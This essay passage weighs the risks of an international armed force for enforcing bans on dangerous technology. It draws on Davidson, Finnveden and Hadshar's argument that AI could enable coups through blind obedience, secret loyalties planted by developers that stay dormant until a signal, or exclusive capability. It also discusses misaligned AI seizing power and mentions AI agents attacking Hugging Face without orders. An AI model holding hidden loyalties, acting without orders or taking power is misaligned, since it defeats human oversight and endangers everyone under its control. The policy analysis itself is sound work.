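Both Deudney's militias and the old plans for an international army rely on a built-in safeguard, since an army needs the cooperation of many people and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament deliberately stalled, and its members voted the decree down within hours.

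Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is about 1 in 23,000. If software replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers decide less independently than this, because they watch one another and fear punishment. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the army replaced him and went ahead.

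Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader with AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer need those people's consent. They describe three ways this could help a small group seize power. The AI systems might openly obey one leader, they might have secret loyalties that their makers built in, or the group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

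An international enforcement force would be an obvious target for such a group. It would already be able to reach any defended site, and it would have strong reasons to automate, since machines react faster than staff officers and have no national loyalties. Automation would also defeat most of the purpose of the quota on nationalities. If volunteers from 34 countries supervised drones that all ran one company's software, it would matter far more whose orders the software followed than where the volunteers' loyalties lay.

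Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree on rules for using AI and build them into AI systems, so that the systems refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts would check the systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make tampering harder. Several parties would have access to the most capable systems, and armed forces would buy from more than one supplier. An enforcement force could apply the last idea by requiring two separately built systems to approve each strike.

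Sharing the best systems widely is awkward for a body that exists to stop people from having dangerous AI, so it would have to share them among a few supervisors and hope that none leaked. Inspectors may also miss hidden loyalties, since a system could behave perfectly until it received a particular signal. A rule against unlawful orders matters most when two rival councils each claim to be the lawful one, but that is also when the rule is hardest to apply. And a system that can refuse a bad order may also refuse a good one, which makes it somewhat less reliable, as has always been true of human soldiers.

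People also disagree about how a human coup would affect the danger of AI itself taking power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* concedes that if the AI handed power to the person who ordered the coup, this would be a sign that it had followed orders. But the commenter thinks an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. That seems right, and it applies equally to a fully automated force that nobody has captured, since AI agents can attack without orders, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

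### Reliable or safe

Every safeguard above makes the force either slower or weaker. Some, such as written orders and a quorum of keys, do so only slightly, and any sensible design would include them. Beyond those, designers have to choose between a force strong enough to stop every violator and one weak enough that others could stop it.

Whether a strong force is safer than a weak one depends on how the danger of the forbidden technology compares with the risk that someone uses the force to take power. As a rough example, suppose that with a weak force the technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A strong force cuts that to 0.1%, but has a 0.5% chance each year of coming under the control of someone who uses it to rule the world. Over 50 years, the chance of disaster is 39% with the weak force and 26% with the strong one. If the technology is less dangerous, with a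 yearly risk of 0.3% that the strong force cuts to 0.03%, the figures become 14% and 23%, and the weak force is safer. Nobody knows the true numbers. The comparison also treats the two disasters as equally bad, although people might recover from a tyranny unless automation let it last indefinitely.

Einstein favored a dominant force, saying in a 1946 radio address that only a world government should have offensive weapons. Bertrand Russell had written during the war that wars would cease only when it was clear beyond reasonable doubt that the aggressor would lose. Clark and Sohn also accepted a dominant force and tried to make it safe with quotas and scattered bases. Bostrom leans toward one too, if the world is as vulnerable as he fears. Deudney accepts less certain enforcement to avoid a single ruler. Scher and colleagues propose no standing international army, so they accept that their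 agreement may fail if the United States or China breaks it.

The great powers keep forces that can coerce weaker countries, but have never agreed to create an international force that could coerce them. Weaker states already live with neighbours or distant powers that can bomb them, so a strong international force would add less to their danger, and it might even protect them if they had a real share in its command. But after the 2011 intervention in Libya, they would have good reason to insist on an expiry date for any mandate to use force.
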